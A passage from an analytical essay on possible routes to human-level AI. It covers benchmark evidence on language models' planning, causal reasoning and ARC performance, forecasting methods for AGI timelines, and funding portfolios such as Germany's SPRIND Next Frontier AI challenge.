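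The usual reply is Sutton's "bitter lesson", which favours computation over built-in human knowledge. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) lists his examples, including games, speech recognition and computer vision. It also gives a reply from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, later a member of AAAI's panel, that these successes all took "substantial amounts of human ingenuity". Brooks has a point, since people first had to invent methods that use computation well. Chess partly supports both sides. Programs that learned from data beat those built on human strategies, but the best program today, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

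Sutton still thinks that adding hand-built symbolic parts is probably a mistake. But his lesson is about learning and search in general, and he wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of human text. People who cite him in support of ever larger language models leave out this part of his view.

It is very hard to tell in advance which of deep learning's faults come from the method itself. For example, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a list of 34 limitations of deep learning from interviews with experts. Ordinary training on more data soon fixed the problems with grammar, but not those with continual learning. The experts were right that the systems of the time had these limitations, but nobody could tell from the list which ones larger models would fix.

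### How the cited failures have held up

The two failures that the CCC cites, planning and causal reasoning, both come with tests, so later models can take them too.

The planning evidence comes from Kambhampati's group, which developed a test called PlanBench in 2022. In one type of task, the model gets a description of some stacked blocks and has to list the moves that would produce another arrangement. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 did far better than earlier models but still fell well short of a perfect score. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) describes a harder trial with 360 new tasks based on the latest International Planning Competition, in which a separate program checked every plan.

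The evidence on causal reasoning comes from CLadder, a test of about 10,000 questions. Some are about what tends to occur together, some about what would happen if someone intervened, and some about what would have happened if things had been different. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports early and later scores, and *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports one for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model.

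The ARC results in the table below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, except for GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-2 score, which comes from OpenAI's table in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning competition tasks | GPT-3.5: none solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 245 of 360 |
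| CLadder (causal reasoning) | GPT-4: 70.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: a little over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3.0% (May 2025) | GPT-6 Astra: 95.0% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at release: 0.50% (March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) |

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. In Corrêa's comparison, Gemini solved 245 tasks and the best conventional planning program solved 234. That lead is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner, but it does show that the two performed at a similar level. Gemini did worse when meaningless names replaced the ordinary words in the tasks, so the words' meanings had given it some help, but it remained competitive with the best conventional programs.

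Conventional planners still have one important advantage in that they follow formal rules and so produce only valid plans, provided someone has described the task correctly. A language model's faulty plan can look just like a good one until somebody checks it. AAAI's panel therefore distinguishes "plausible" reasoning from reasoning with guarantees, which it considers particularly important for AI that acts on its own. The complaint about language models has thus shifted from their abilities to their reliability.

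Adding a symbolic planner helps some models much more than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system in which language models translate a task into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a symbolic planner solves it. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, the system raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. The larger GPT-5.4 also improved a great deal and scored 100% on three of the four sets. But Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without it. At least on these tasks, developers can get nearly the same result by training a better model.

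The causal scores are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* finds that the code that generates CLadder's questions makes answers predictable at three levels. A model could exploit any of them to answer correctly without causal reasoning. *CRAwDAD* reports scores of 89% to 92% for three early reasoning models, but on only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of about 6 points.

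CLadder also doesn't test a skill people often need in everyday life, which is judging whether the evidence supports a causal claim at all. Each question supplies the information needed to answer it, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. If coffee drinkers live longer, for example, a careful adviser would ask whether they differ from other people in some other way before recommending coffee, and a high CLadder score doesn't show that a model would do the same.

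The ARC results are the most serious problem for the sceptics, because Chollet designed the test to resist the advantages of training on more data. His reasoning may still be sound, since a test can fail to measure what its designer intended. But a critic who in 2025 cited the 3.0% score as evidence against deep learning should also take the 95.0% score into account.

The result on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gap supports the view that a neural network alone isn't enough, but it is a poor argument for replacing the network, because both set-ups used the same model.

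Both camps should be careful with scores like these, since a bad test may understate an ability as well as exaggerate it. In AAAI's survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research.

### Do reasoning models count as scaling?

Most of the later results come from reasoning models, which developers train with rewards for correct answers and which work through a problem at length before replying. Valmeekam and colleagues describe OpenAI's claim that it built o1 to escape the normal limitations of language models. If that makes o1 a new kind of model, the doubters were right that scaling the old kind would not be enough. But their prediction looks much less accurate if reasoning models are just another form of scaling.

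Reasoning models are better described as a new method within deep learning. They are still neural networks, usually transformers, and developers still train them by adjusting weights. Developers changed the training signal and the amount of computation spent on each answer, then scaled up the new method as they had the old one. The invention alone did not solve everything, since o3 was already a reasoning model when it scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Companies disclose too little about their leading models for outsiders to say how much of the later improvement came from scale and how much from further inventions.

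Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI can also claim some of the credit. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems during training, the neural model is learning from a symbolic system. AAAI's panel treats research on reasoning models and on neuro-symbolic systems as two ways to make language models' reasoning more dependable, and it cites DeepSeek-R1 in a passage that mentions combining reasoning with learning. But the finished model can answer without the checker, so using a checker in training is a much smaller change than most neuro-symbolic researchers have in mind.

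It isn't clear whether the survey's respondents counted reasoning models among "current AI approaches". OpenAI had announced o1 by September 2024, while the panel was at work, so some may have included them and others may not. Progress over the past 18 months counts against the view that no system descended from GPT-4 would succeed, but it does little to weaken the narrower view that larger versions of GPT-4 would fall short.

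### What has not narrowed

Models can mostly handle planning, causal questions and unfamiliar puzzles within one session. The remaining faults tend to appear over longer periods, in the physical world or during training.

Continual learning shows the least progress. *Continual Learning*, an essay on a researcher's personal website, puts current systems "at zero" on long-term memory and continual learning. It argues that forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in language or vision but have no such trend here, so any confident date for AGI is an illusion if AGI requires continual learning. This is a good argument against confident dates, including distant ones, because a score of zero gives very little indication of how long systems will stay there. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was close to zero in March 2026 and above 60% six months later.

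Data efficiency has improved only in how few examples a trained model needs for a new task. A model that solves an ARC puzzle learns a rule from a handful of examples, which is what Chollet asked for, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Mao's result suggests that built-in structure could reduce the training data needed for some tasks. Nobody has shown a similar reduction for a general-purpose model.

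High energy use is a different kind of problem from a missing ability. It makes an alternative to deep learning desirable now, but necessary only if power runs short or becomes too expensive before deep learning reaches the goal. Better chips and smaller models can delay these limits without a new paradigm, while larger training runs bring them closer.

AI systems are still much worse at physical tasks than at language. In the robot experiments described earlier, the best model picked up an object and put it in the right place in only about half of its attempts. AAAI's panel argues that a system which only reads or watches video cannot learn how to act for itself. Yet the panel also writes, in its chapter on embodied AI, that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to intelligent robots that perform as well as people. Only 20% of those who answered the questions on this topic thought robots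 were essential to research on embodied AI, while 52% called them useful. Since the leading robot systems use neural networks, their failures are mainly a reason to train those networks on something other than text.

### Experts' record on the speed of progress

Experts who expect these faults to last may be too pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, compared its panel's expectations with recent benchmark results. It says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that these results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

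The institute's panel forecast test scores, while AAAI's members, a different group, gave opinions about how to reach AGI. But both judgements depend partly on how quickly current systems will overcome their faults. If experts generally underestimate that speed, some of the 76% probably doubted scaling because they expected certain failures to last longer than those failures did.

The institute's finding is about the speed of progress, which doesn't show which method caused it. Scores could beat the experts' predictions because larger models worked better than expected or because researchers found new ways to train them. The first explanation would be evidence against the answer the 76% gave, while the second would be consistent with it.

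## What can a map of pathways tell a forecaster?

Forecasters want to know how likely something is to happen by a certain date, but most maps of pathways contain neither probabilities nor dates. The CCC, for example, required only that its six futures be possible. A forecaster can start from such a map but has to add the probabilities and dates.

The outcome being forecast needs a definition that people can check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These outcomes sound alike, but their dates are 69 years apart. The definition should also specify which pathway gets credit if, say, a language model reaches the goal by calling a symbolic planner.

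The outcome also needs a deadline, and every step has to be finished by then. If robots can't learn delicate work until simulators improve, a better simulator that arrives a month before the deadline leaves too little time for the robots to learn.

Each step then needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Forecasters who forget this can get almost any answer by dividing a route into more steps. Ten steps at 90% each give a 35% chance of overall success, but a team that has managed nine of them probably has the money and skill for the tenth. Dependency graphs show which steps affect each other, though usually not how strongly.

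A forecaster should also assign some probability to routes that nobody has listed. People who made earlier maps were bad at naming the methods that worked, so this probability shouldn't be tiny.

### A milestone that two routes share

Suppose, as an illustration, that only two routes could lead to human-level AI by 2040. A world-model route needs reliable planning over long tasks (a) and continual learning (b). A neuro-symbolic route needs continual learning (b) and a general way to connect networks to logic (c). Assume the milestones are independent and their chances by 2040 are 0.5 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.3 for c.

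The world-model route then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the neuro-symbolic route has 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. For at least one of them to succeed, b has to arrive together with a or c:

P(at least one route) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.39

A forecaster who treated the routes as independent would get 1 − 0.70 × 0.82, or about 0.43. That counts b twice, as if continual learning could be achieved for one route but not the other. The error is small here but grows with the number of routes. If five routes all needed b, and each also needed its own milestone with a chance of 0.5, the true chance that at least one succeeds would be 58%, but assuming independence would give 83%. This matters for real maps because several of their pathways may depend on the same missing ability.

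The calculation also shows that b is the milestone to watch. If b arrives, the chance of success rises from 39% to 65%, and if b fails, it falls to zero. Milestone a matters less, since the chance of success is 60% if it arrives and 18% if it doesn't. Failure of the world-model route would also lower the neuro-symbolic route's chance from 18% to about 13%, because the missing piece may have been b.

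Independence is a strong assumption, since one well-funded laboratory might achieve both a and b. If b has a chance of 0.8 when a arrives and 0.4 when it doesn't, the overall chance of b is still 0.6, but the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to 46%. If the milestones are independent, adding a 10% chance that some unlisted route succeeds raises the total to 45%. Either change affects the answer more than correcting the double counting did, and a forecaster would have very little evidence for the new numbers.

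### Does needing a new paradigm put AGI far off?

Some people reason, without doing the calculation, that if language models can't become AGI, AGI must be a long way off. Scott Alexander disputes this in his blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long new paradigms usually take to arrive.

His answer relies on a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion post, explains it with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be very surprising, because it would mean the visitor had arrived at the very end of a very long wait. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

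The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment. Let T be the full time between one paradigm and its successor, and t the time that has passed so far. At a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within the next s years if T is no more than t + s, which means that t/T is at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is

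P(successor within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(s + t)

For the ten-minute geyser, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important successor within the next three years is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. The chance reaches 50% after nine more years, in 2035. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is about 24% within the next five years and reaches 50% in 2042.

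He matches these cases to LeCun and Marcus. LeCun would keep deep learning, so he is waiting for a change about as large as the transformer, while Marcus may be waiting for a larger one. Under the rule, even Marcus should allow a fair chance that the change comes by the early 2030s.

The same formula gives a 10% chance that no advance as significant as the transformer will arrive for another 81 years.

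### Testing the rule

The result depends heavily on the starting event. The table applies the formula to landmarks from Alexander's own list.

| Starting event | Years since, in 2026 | Successor within 3 years | Successor within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
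| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

Small disagreements about dates barely change the estimates. Dating the start of deep learning to 2012 instead of 2010 raises the three-year figure only from 16% to 18%. The choice of row matters far more, because each row represents an advance of a different size, and experts disagree about how large an advance AGI requires.

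The most serious gap in Alexander's argument is that the formula gives the chance of any successor, whereas he needs the chance of one that makes AGI possible. The transformer was a big enough advance to count as a successor to deep learning's first successes, but it wasn't enough for AGI by itself. If the next advance on that scale has a one-in-three chance of supplying what is missing, the 25% falls to about 8%.

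There are too few past cases to test the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds of a successor by 1985 and a 21% chance of no successor before 2010, when modern deep learning arrived. In 2016, it would have given a 14% chance of a successor to deep learning within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. Neither result is surprising enough to count against the rule. Alexander's list also includes only the ancestors of today's language models, so it leaves out paradigms such as expert systems. Jensen and colleagues count three changes of paradigm since 1956, or about one every 23 years. If such changes come at a steady average rate, the chance of one in any three-year period is about 12%.

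To the objection that the easy ideas have gone, Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace. He also expects AI systems to help, so he treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait. Under the formula, if researchers now search twice as fast as they have since 2017, the next three years count as six, and the chance rises to 40%. If the remaining ideas are twice as hard to find, the three years count as one and a half, and the chance falls to 14%.

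More researchers help only if some of them look for a successor to the current paradigm. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator (2026) counted the papers at AAAI's annual conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Those papers may contain the next paradigm, but many of the new researchers are clearly working on the current one. Alexander himself thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works.

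He expects this to change quickly if scaling fails. He thinks the companies would be confused for a few months, then try existing proposals until one worked, and progress would resume at the old rate. This assumes that one of the proposals works. Such a quick recovery is plausible with a new sequence architecture, which can run in existing data centres. It is much less plausible with neuromorphic chips, which someone would have to design and manufacture in large numbers, or with robots that need years of recorded experience.

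A new idea also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computing power ready. With no lag, the rule gives a 5/14, or 36%, chance that a successor will be in use within five years. With a two-year lag, the successor has to appear within three years, so the chance falls to 25%, and with a five-year lag it is zero. But the successor may already exist in a little-noticed paper, in which case part of the lag is over.

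The companion post recommends the rule only under "true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. People who follow AI know something about it, so they should treat 25% as a starting point and adjust it. The argument still supports Alexander's main point, that needing a new paradigm is not by itself a reason to expect AGI late. Someone who expects it late would have to add a reason, such as the number of separate advances required.

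### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues group experts by what they think AGI requires. Those who think scaling is enough tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs targeted innovations expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Alexander's even-odds dates, 2035 and 2042, both fall in the middle group's range. His argument is therefore less radical than it sounds, and differs from that group's view mainly by emphasizing the early part of the distribution.

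Standard forecasting methods handle new paradigms poorly. Forecasters who extend trends in computing power or test scores assume that the trends will continue, so they can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Models based on computing power often compare available computation with estimates of what the brain uses, which vary by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues point out that these models also assume that brain-sized computation would lead to AGI. Prediction markets need verifiable outcomes, so their targets are usually easier than what most people have in mind, and the predicted dates are therefore earlier.

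Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because it hasn't arrived. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like past forecasts that had failed. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares forecasts from five groups of experts and concludes that none seems especially reliable.

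Test scores are a poor substitute for a track record because tests become too easy as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. In a review published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues point to FrontierMath as a more durable test. Its designers meant its research-level problems to last far longer than ordinary tests. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated.

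Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human authors, who directed, checked and revised the text, say it is not a systematic review of the literature. It is also inconsistent in at least one place. One chapter reports a score of roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but a table in the next chapter lists that test among those on which models remain well below expert level. The review is a useful guide to the methods and their faults, but its claims about current abilities need checking against other sources.

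Maps could fill part of the gap, since they describe the breaks that trends leave out. A forecaster could make one forecast assuming current methods are enough and another assuming they aren't, then weight each by how likely its assumption is. Forecasters already combine methods this way. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author explicitly weighted three ways of anchoring the same model.

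Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI by 2035 has a 60% chance if current methods are enough and a 20% chance if they aren't. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should forecast 40%. Someone who is 75% sure that current methods aren't enough should forecast 30%. A large disagreement about scaling therefore produces only a modest disagreement about the date, unless the second person also has a reason to think the 20% should be much lower.

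The RAND review suggests watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for scaling gets stronger if the resulting models do well on new kinds of problems, questions about causes and long tasks, while the case for a new design gets stronger if they stay brittle despite the extra computation. But even a good result might not show whether scale or a new training method caused it.

### The end of an earlier boom

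Senator looks to the 1980s for guidance, when companies rushed to build expert systems, rule-based programs like the one that diagnosed infections. Estimates of the investment in 1985 alone are typically around $1 billion. The programs gave unreliable answers near the limits of what their rules covered, couldn't learn, and were expensive to maintain. They also often solved only a small part of the customer's problem. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little effort, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. Funding fell, and researchers avoided the term "AI" in their proposals.

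An old method can lose its dominance and remain in wide use. Expert systems survived as rule-processing that database companies such as Oracle built into their products, where it became one technique among many. Language models could likewise become the part of a larger system that handles language, while a world model does the planning. A forecast that "language models will be replaced" would then be hard to score.

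The boom also shows how hard it can be to spot a successor. Case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, became popular as a way to fix the faults of expert systems and dominated AAAI's 1990 conference. Statistical learning, then beginning to emerge from research laboratories, turned out to matter far more. A map based on the most popular topics of 1990 would probably have given case-based reasoning the most prominent place.

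In the 1980s, firms such as Symbolics sold workstations designed for AI programs, but general-purpose machines with many more customers overtook them. Makers of neuromorphic chips face a similar problem, since they compete with GPUs, which have an enormous market and improve quickly. Senator notes that today's specialised AI hardware comes from some of the richest companies in the world, which makes the GPU much harder to displace than those workstations were.

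Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and money disappears. In realism, expectations come down slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it the most likely, but gives no probabilities. Comparison with a single past boom can suggest what could happen but can't show how likely each outcome is, and the current boom differs in scale, with corporate investment in AI above $252 billion in 2024.

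Senator closes with the CCC's six futures, which he considers promising areas for research however the boom ends. That may be sound research advice, but it means no outcome of the boom would count as evidence against any of the six.

### What would make a map testable

Mapmakers could start by attaching dates to milestones. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a specific course of events, so people can compare it with what happened. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts the actual pace at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario may still turn out badly wrong, but readers have learned something from it in little more than a year, which they can't do with a list of possibilities.

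Sarma and colleagues recommend regular forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a track record. They cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback can evidently help, but forecasters who learn to predict next year's scores may not be able to predict a new paradigm.

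A milestone is most useful when supporters of different pathways expect different results. Suppose supporters of world models give an 80% chance that by 2029 a robot that plans with one will tidy unfamiliar kitchens using a tenth of the training data its rivals need. Supporters of vision-language-action models give this a 20% chance. If it happens, an observer who began undecided between the two camps should be 80% confident that the world-model camp is right. If both camps had said 70%, the observer would learn nothing from the event about which was right. "AI will get better at handling objects" is a poor milestone because almost everyone expects it.

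The camps also have to agree on the conditions and scoring beforehand, or the losing side can object to them, as it could with the existing robot experiments.

Finally, each pathway needs a stated condition for dropping it from the map. GESDA's older page came close by tying the alternatives' prospects to scaling laws, but it didn't say how long the laws had to hold. A more specific condition might be that mapmakers stop listing neuromorphic AI as a route to human-level AI by 2040 if, by 2032, no neuromorphic system has trained a competitive language model using less energy than GPUs. Engineers could still develop the chips for drones and sensors.

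Dropping a pathway from the map because it missed a milestone can be too strict. Neural networks had lost out to hand-coded rules by 1971, and a strict mapmaker would probably have removed them decades before they succeeded. So a missed milestone should lower a pathway's estimated chance of reaching a particular goal by a particular date, and mapmakers should allow the pathway back if the obstacle that stopped it disappears.

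## How do funders and governments act on these maps?

Jensen and colleagues argue at the end of the CCC paper that funders can back several pathways without knowing which one will work. They write that government money paid for most of the decades of academic research behind today's neural networks. Because the success of neural networks was hard to foresee, they explain, funders deliberately supported several paradigms at once. They want the US government to take this approach again.

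Jensen and colleagues don't expect companies to pursue alternative pathways. AI companies build on much the same research and have little to protect their products from rivals, so they concentrate on shipping quickly and extending what already works. Pathways that draw on several disciplines, such as neuromorphic, quantum and embodied AI, typically need dedicated institutes with steady federal funding, where specialists work side by side long enough for collaborations to develop. Jensen and colleagues also appeal to the national interest, warning that the next AI revolution could otherwise be centred in another country.

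The history is weaker support than it seems because Jensen and colleagues cite no funding records to show that the strategy was deliberate, and they describe only the paradigm that succeeded. A fair test would also count what governments spent on paradigms that failed, although a portfolio can be worth its cost even if most of it fails.

### What spreading the money buys

Suppose a government funds ten approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten succeed or fail together, it is 5%. The average number of successes is 0.5 in both cases, but the government needs only one success.

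Real pathways probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all ten approaches need continual learning, which has a 25% chance of being developed, and each would then have an independent 20% chance of success. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 22%. Adding ten more such approaches raises it only to 25%, whereas with fully independent approaches it would rise from 40% to 64%. The government might do better to spend the extra money on continual learning. If that raised the chance of developing it from 25% to 30%, the original ten approaches would have a 27% chance of producing at least one success.

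Dividing money among too many approaches can also leave each one below the scale it needs. Suppose the budget is €100 million, and each approach has a 5% chance of success with at least €20 million but none with less. Splitting the budget equally among five approaches gives a 23% chance of at least one success if they are independent, but splitting it among ten gives no chance. Jensen and colleagues accept that such thresholds exist, since they want institutes with a "critical mass" of talent. But they don't say how large that is, so their argument for funding several paradigms doesn't show that a given budget could support all six.

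Another objection is that they belong to the community that would receive much of the money. Seven of the nine work at universities, and the paper states that universities typically excel at long-term, paradigm-shifting research. The CCC also says its work includes communicating research visions to policymakers. None of this is hidden or makes the argument wrong, and the people who know most about neuromorphic chips are usually those who build them.

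Their interest matters most for their claim that exploring new paradigms takes a sustained effort that "only government funding typically supports". Investors have since put about a billion dollars each into two companies that develop world models, so the claim now looks weaker for that pathway. But most private money still goes elsewhere. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counts nearly $400 billion raised by the leading AI labs and $15 billion by newer labs pursuing general intelligence in *The Rise of the NeoLab*. The second figure includes labs that broke away from the leaders, so the amount invested in real alternatives is probably smaller.

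### A competition for the next paradigm

SPRIND, the German innovation agency, is already funding a portfolio of this kind. It announced its Next Frontier AI Challenge in Copenhagen in December 2025. In *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), the agency explained that almost all the companies developing the leading models are American or Chinese, and that Europe will become more dependent on them unless it trains its own models. Rafael Laguna, SPRIND's founding director, thinks that catching up with the United States and China is unrealistic and that Germany is more likely to do well by innovating, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Experte sieht Chancen für Deutschland, bei der KI international noch aufzuholen* (2026).

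The competition has a budget of €125 million, the largest of any SPRIND challenge, as the agency says in SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026). Teams from anywhere in Europe could apply, including Britain and Switzerland, and SPRIND takes no shares in return for its money. The competition lasts 24 months and has three stages, which The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* describes in detail:

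| Stage | Length | Teams | Maximum per team | What each team should produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | Up to 10 | €3 million | First evidence for its idea, such as a technical report or an experiment |
| 2 | 8 months | Up to 6 | €8 million | Production-ready engineering, proof that the approach scales, and the first trade secrets |
| 3 | 9 months | Up to 3 | €15.5 million | A working prototype, applications in testing, and documents for investors |

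If every place is filled, the grants add up to €124.5 million, with each winning team receiving up to €26.5 million. SPRIND then wants to help each of the three winners raise up to €1 billion outside this budget from public and private investors.

SPRIND's examples of suitable work overlap with the maps. They include state-space, energy-based, diffusion and joint-embedding models, as well as world models, embodied AI, neuro-symbolic AI and new training methods. They also include foundation models for science, such as those for designing proteins or materials, and teams of agents that use a new theory of coordination. The list omits neuromorphic, human-centred and quantum AI, which are three of the CCC's six futures, but it is only illustrative.

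SPRIND is more precise about what it excludes: small improvements to the transformer, copies of models such as Llama, more efficient ways to compress or run existing designs, ordinary agent systems, and models fine-tuned for a single field. It also rejects proposals whose main idea is to scale up.

### Choosing by the size of the gain

To enter, a team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on at least one key measure. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) gives data efficiency, energy consumption and the ability to learn continuously as examples.

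SPRIND asks how much better the result would be, whereas the CCC's task force asked what kind of approach a future was and whether it had both a goal and a means of reaching it. SPRIND can therefore fund a promising idea that fits none of the pathways on a map, and it mostly avoids arguing over what counts as a new paradigm. It can't avoid this completely, because its exclusions depend on the kind of approach. For example, a team that promised a tenfold energy saving from better compression alone could still fail to qualify.

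Whether a system achieves a tenfold gain also depends on how much of it is measured. The Loihi 2 object-recognition experiment, for example, could count as a 183-fold energy saving if the team measured only the learning step, or as a saving of at most 15% if it measured the whole system.

The baseline can also move. If ordinary models halved their energy use every year, they would use a quarter as much by the end of the competition, and a team that had achieved its tenfold gain over the 2026 level would be only 2.5 times as efficient as its rivals. Continual learning has no agreed scale, and if current systems score zero, as one essayist claims, a tenfold target would also be zero.

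The rule also favours approaches that are close to working. In 1971 few neural-network researchers could have credibly promised a tenfold gain within two years, let alone a product. SPRIND wants teams with a plan for reaching the market, so its challenge doesn't replace the patient funding that Jensen and colleagues describe.

### The ten teams

In July 2026 SPRIND chose ten teams from applicants in more than 30 countries. Three are based in Germany, two each in Britain, France and Switzerland, and one in Italy. SPRIND names eight: Aionic Labs, UMA, Weight Space Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Paradigma, After Labs, Feyer and Ontic Labs. The other two are working in secret for now.

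Some of the teams are building world models for robots, including models that update with every interaction. Others work on live measurements from real-world equipment, on automating scientific discovery, or on algorithms that invent industrial hardware. One of the more unusual ideas is to make language models more efficient by training a foundation model on the weights of other neural networks instead of text or pictures.

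Cyber Valley, a German AI research network, describes two of the teams. Ontic Labs wants its model to learn how objects move and interact, so that robots can predict what will happen next. Feyer combines AI with physics simulations to design equipment for fields such as microscopy and chip manufacturing. Feyer's work sounds more like a use of AI than a new way to build it. According to OECD's *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026), an entry in a database of government AI policies, the challenge is meant for new kinds of models, not applications.

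World models and embodied AI are well represented, while none of the published descriptions mentions neuromorphic, quantum or neuro-symbolic AI. This could mean the jury found those proposals weaker, or that few good teams applied. SPRIND hasn't published the rejected applications, so outsiders can't tell which.

According to SPRIND, all ten teams are still in the competition, and the first cut is due in early 2027. The agency has also started a similar challenge for robotics, with up to €90 million for up to 15 teams over 36 months. One of the teams it has picked is TakTile Robotics (Cyber Valley, *TakTile Robotics selected for SPRIND’s Robotics Challenge*, 2026).

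### Is it enough money?

Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, concedes that €125 million is not enough to catch up with American and Chinese companies and calls it only a first step, according to tportal's *Njemačka kreće u lov na Ameriku i Kinu milijunskim projektom*. Even a winner's €26.5 million is less than a tenth of the estimated computing cost of one leading training run. Some alternatives, such as small world models, are cheap to try, so the shortfall matters less in the first stage than at the end, when investors will decide whether to fund scaling up a winning approach.

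The three stages are a sensible answer to the problem of thin funding, because they start with many small grants and then concentrate the money. How well this works depends on how much the jury can learn from the early stages, and successors to a paradigm are notoriously hard to spot. Suppose again that each of the ten approaches has an independent 5% chance of success if it gets enough money. If the jury picked the three finalists at random, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 14%. If it could always recognise an approach that would succeed, the chance would stay at 40%.

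The jurors may not all be looking for the same thing. In interviews published by SPRIND, Philipp Herzig, chief technology officer of SAP, says a breakthrough would be "evidence of a different capability trajectory", while Yu-Ting Kuo, of Hughes Hall in Cambridge, says the real breakthrough is "conceptual, not computational". A team with an original idea but poor early results might impress Kuo more than Herzig.

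Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the challenge and sits on its jury, notes that three new AI companies in Europe have raised very large early rounds, and he thinks the continent needs thirty companies funded on that scale. If each company had an independent 5% chance of success, going from three to thirty would raise the chance of at least one success from 14% to 79%. Funding thirty at a billion euros each would cost €30 billion.

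### China's alternatives

Many American supporters of a portfolio of AI approaches cite China. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that American companies have bet almost everything on language models while the Chinese state supports several routes to general AI.

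The Chinese scientists it quotes make much the same complaints as Western critics. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says that language models need too much data and computation, forget what they have learned, reason poorly and don't detect their own errors. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, objects that the models don't truly understand the physical world.

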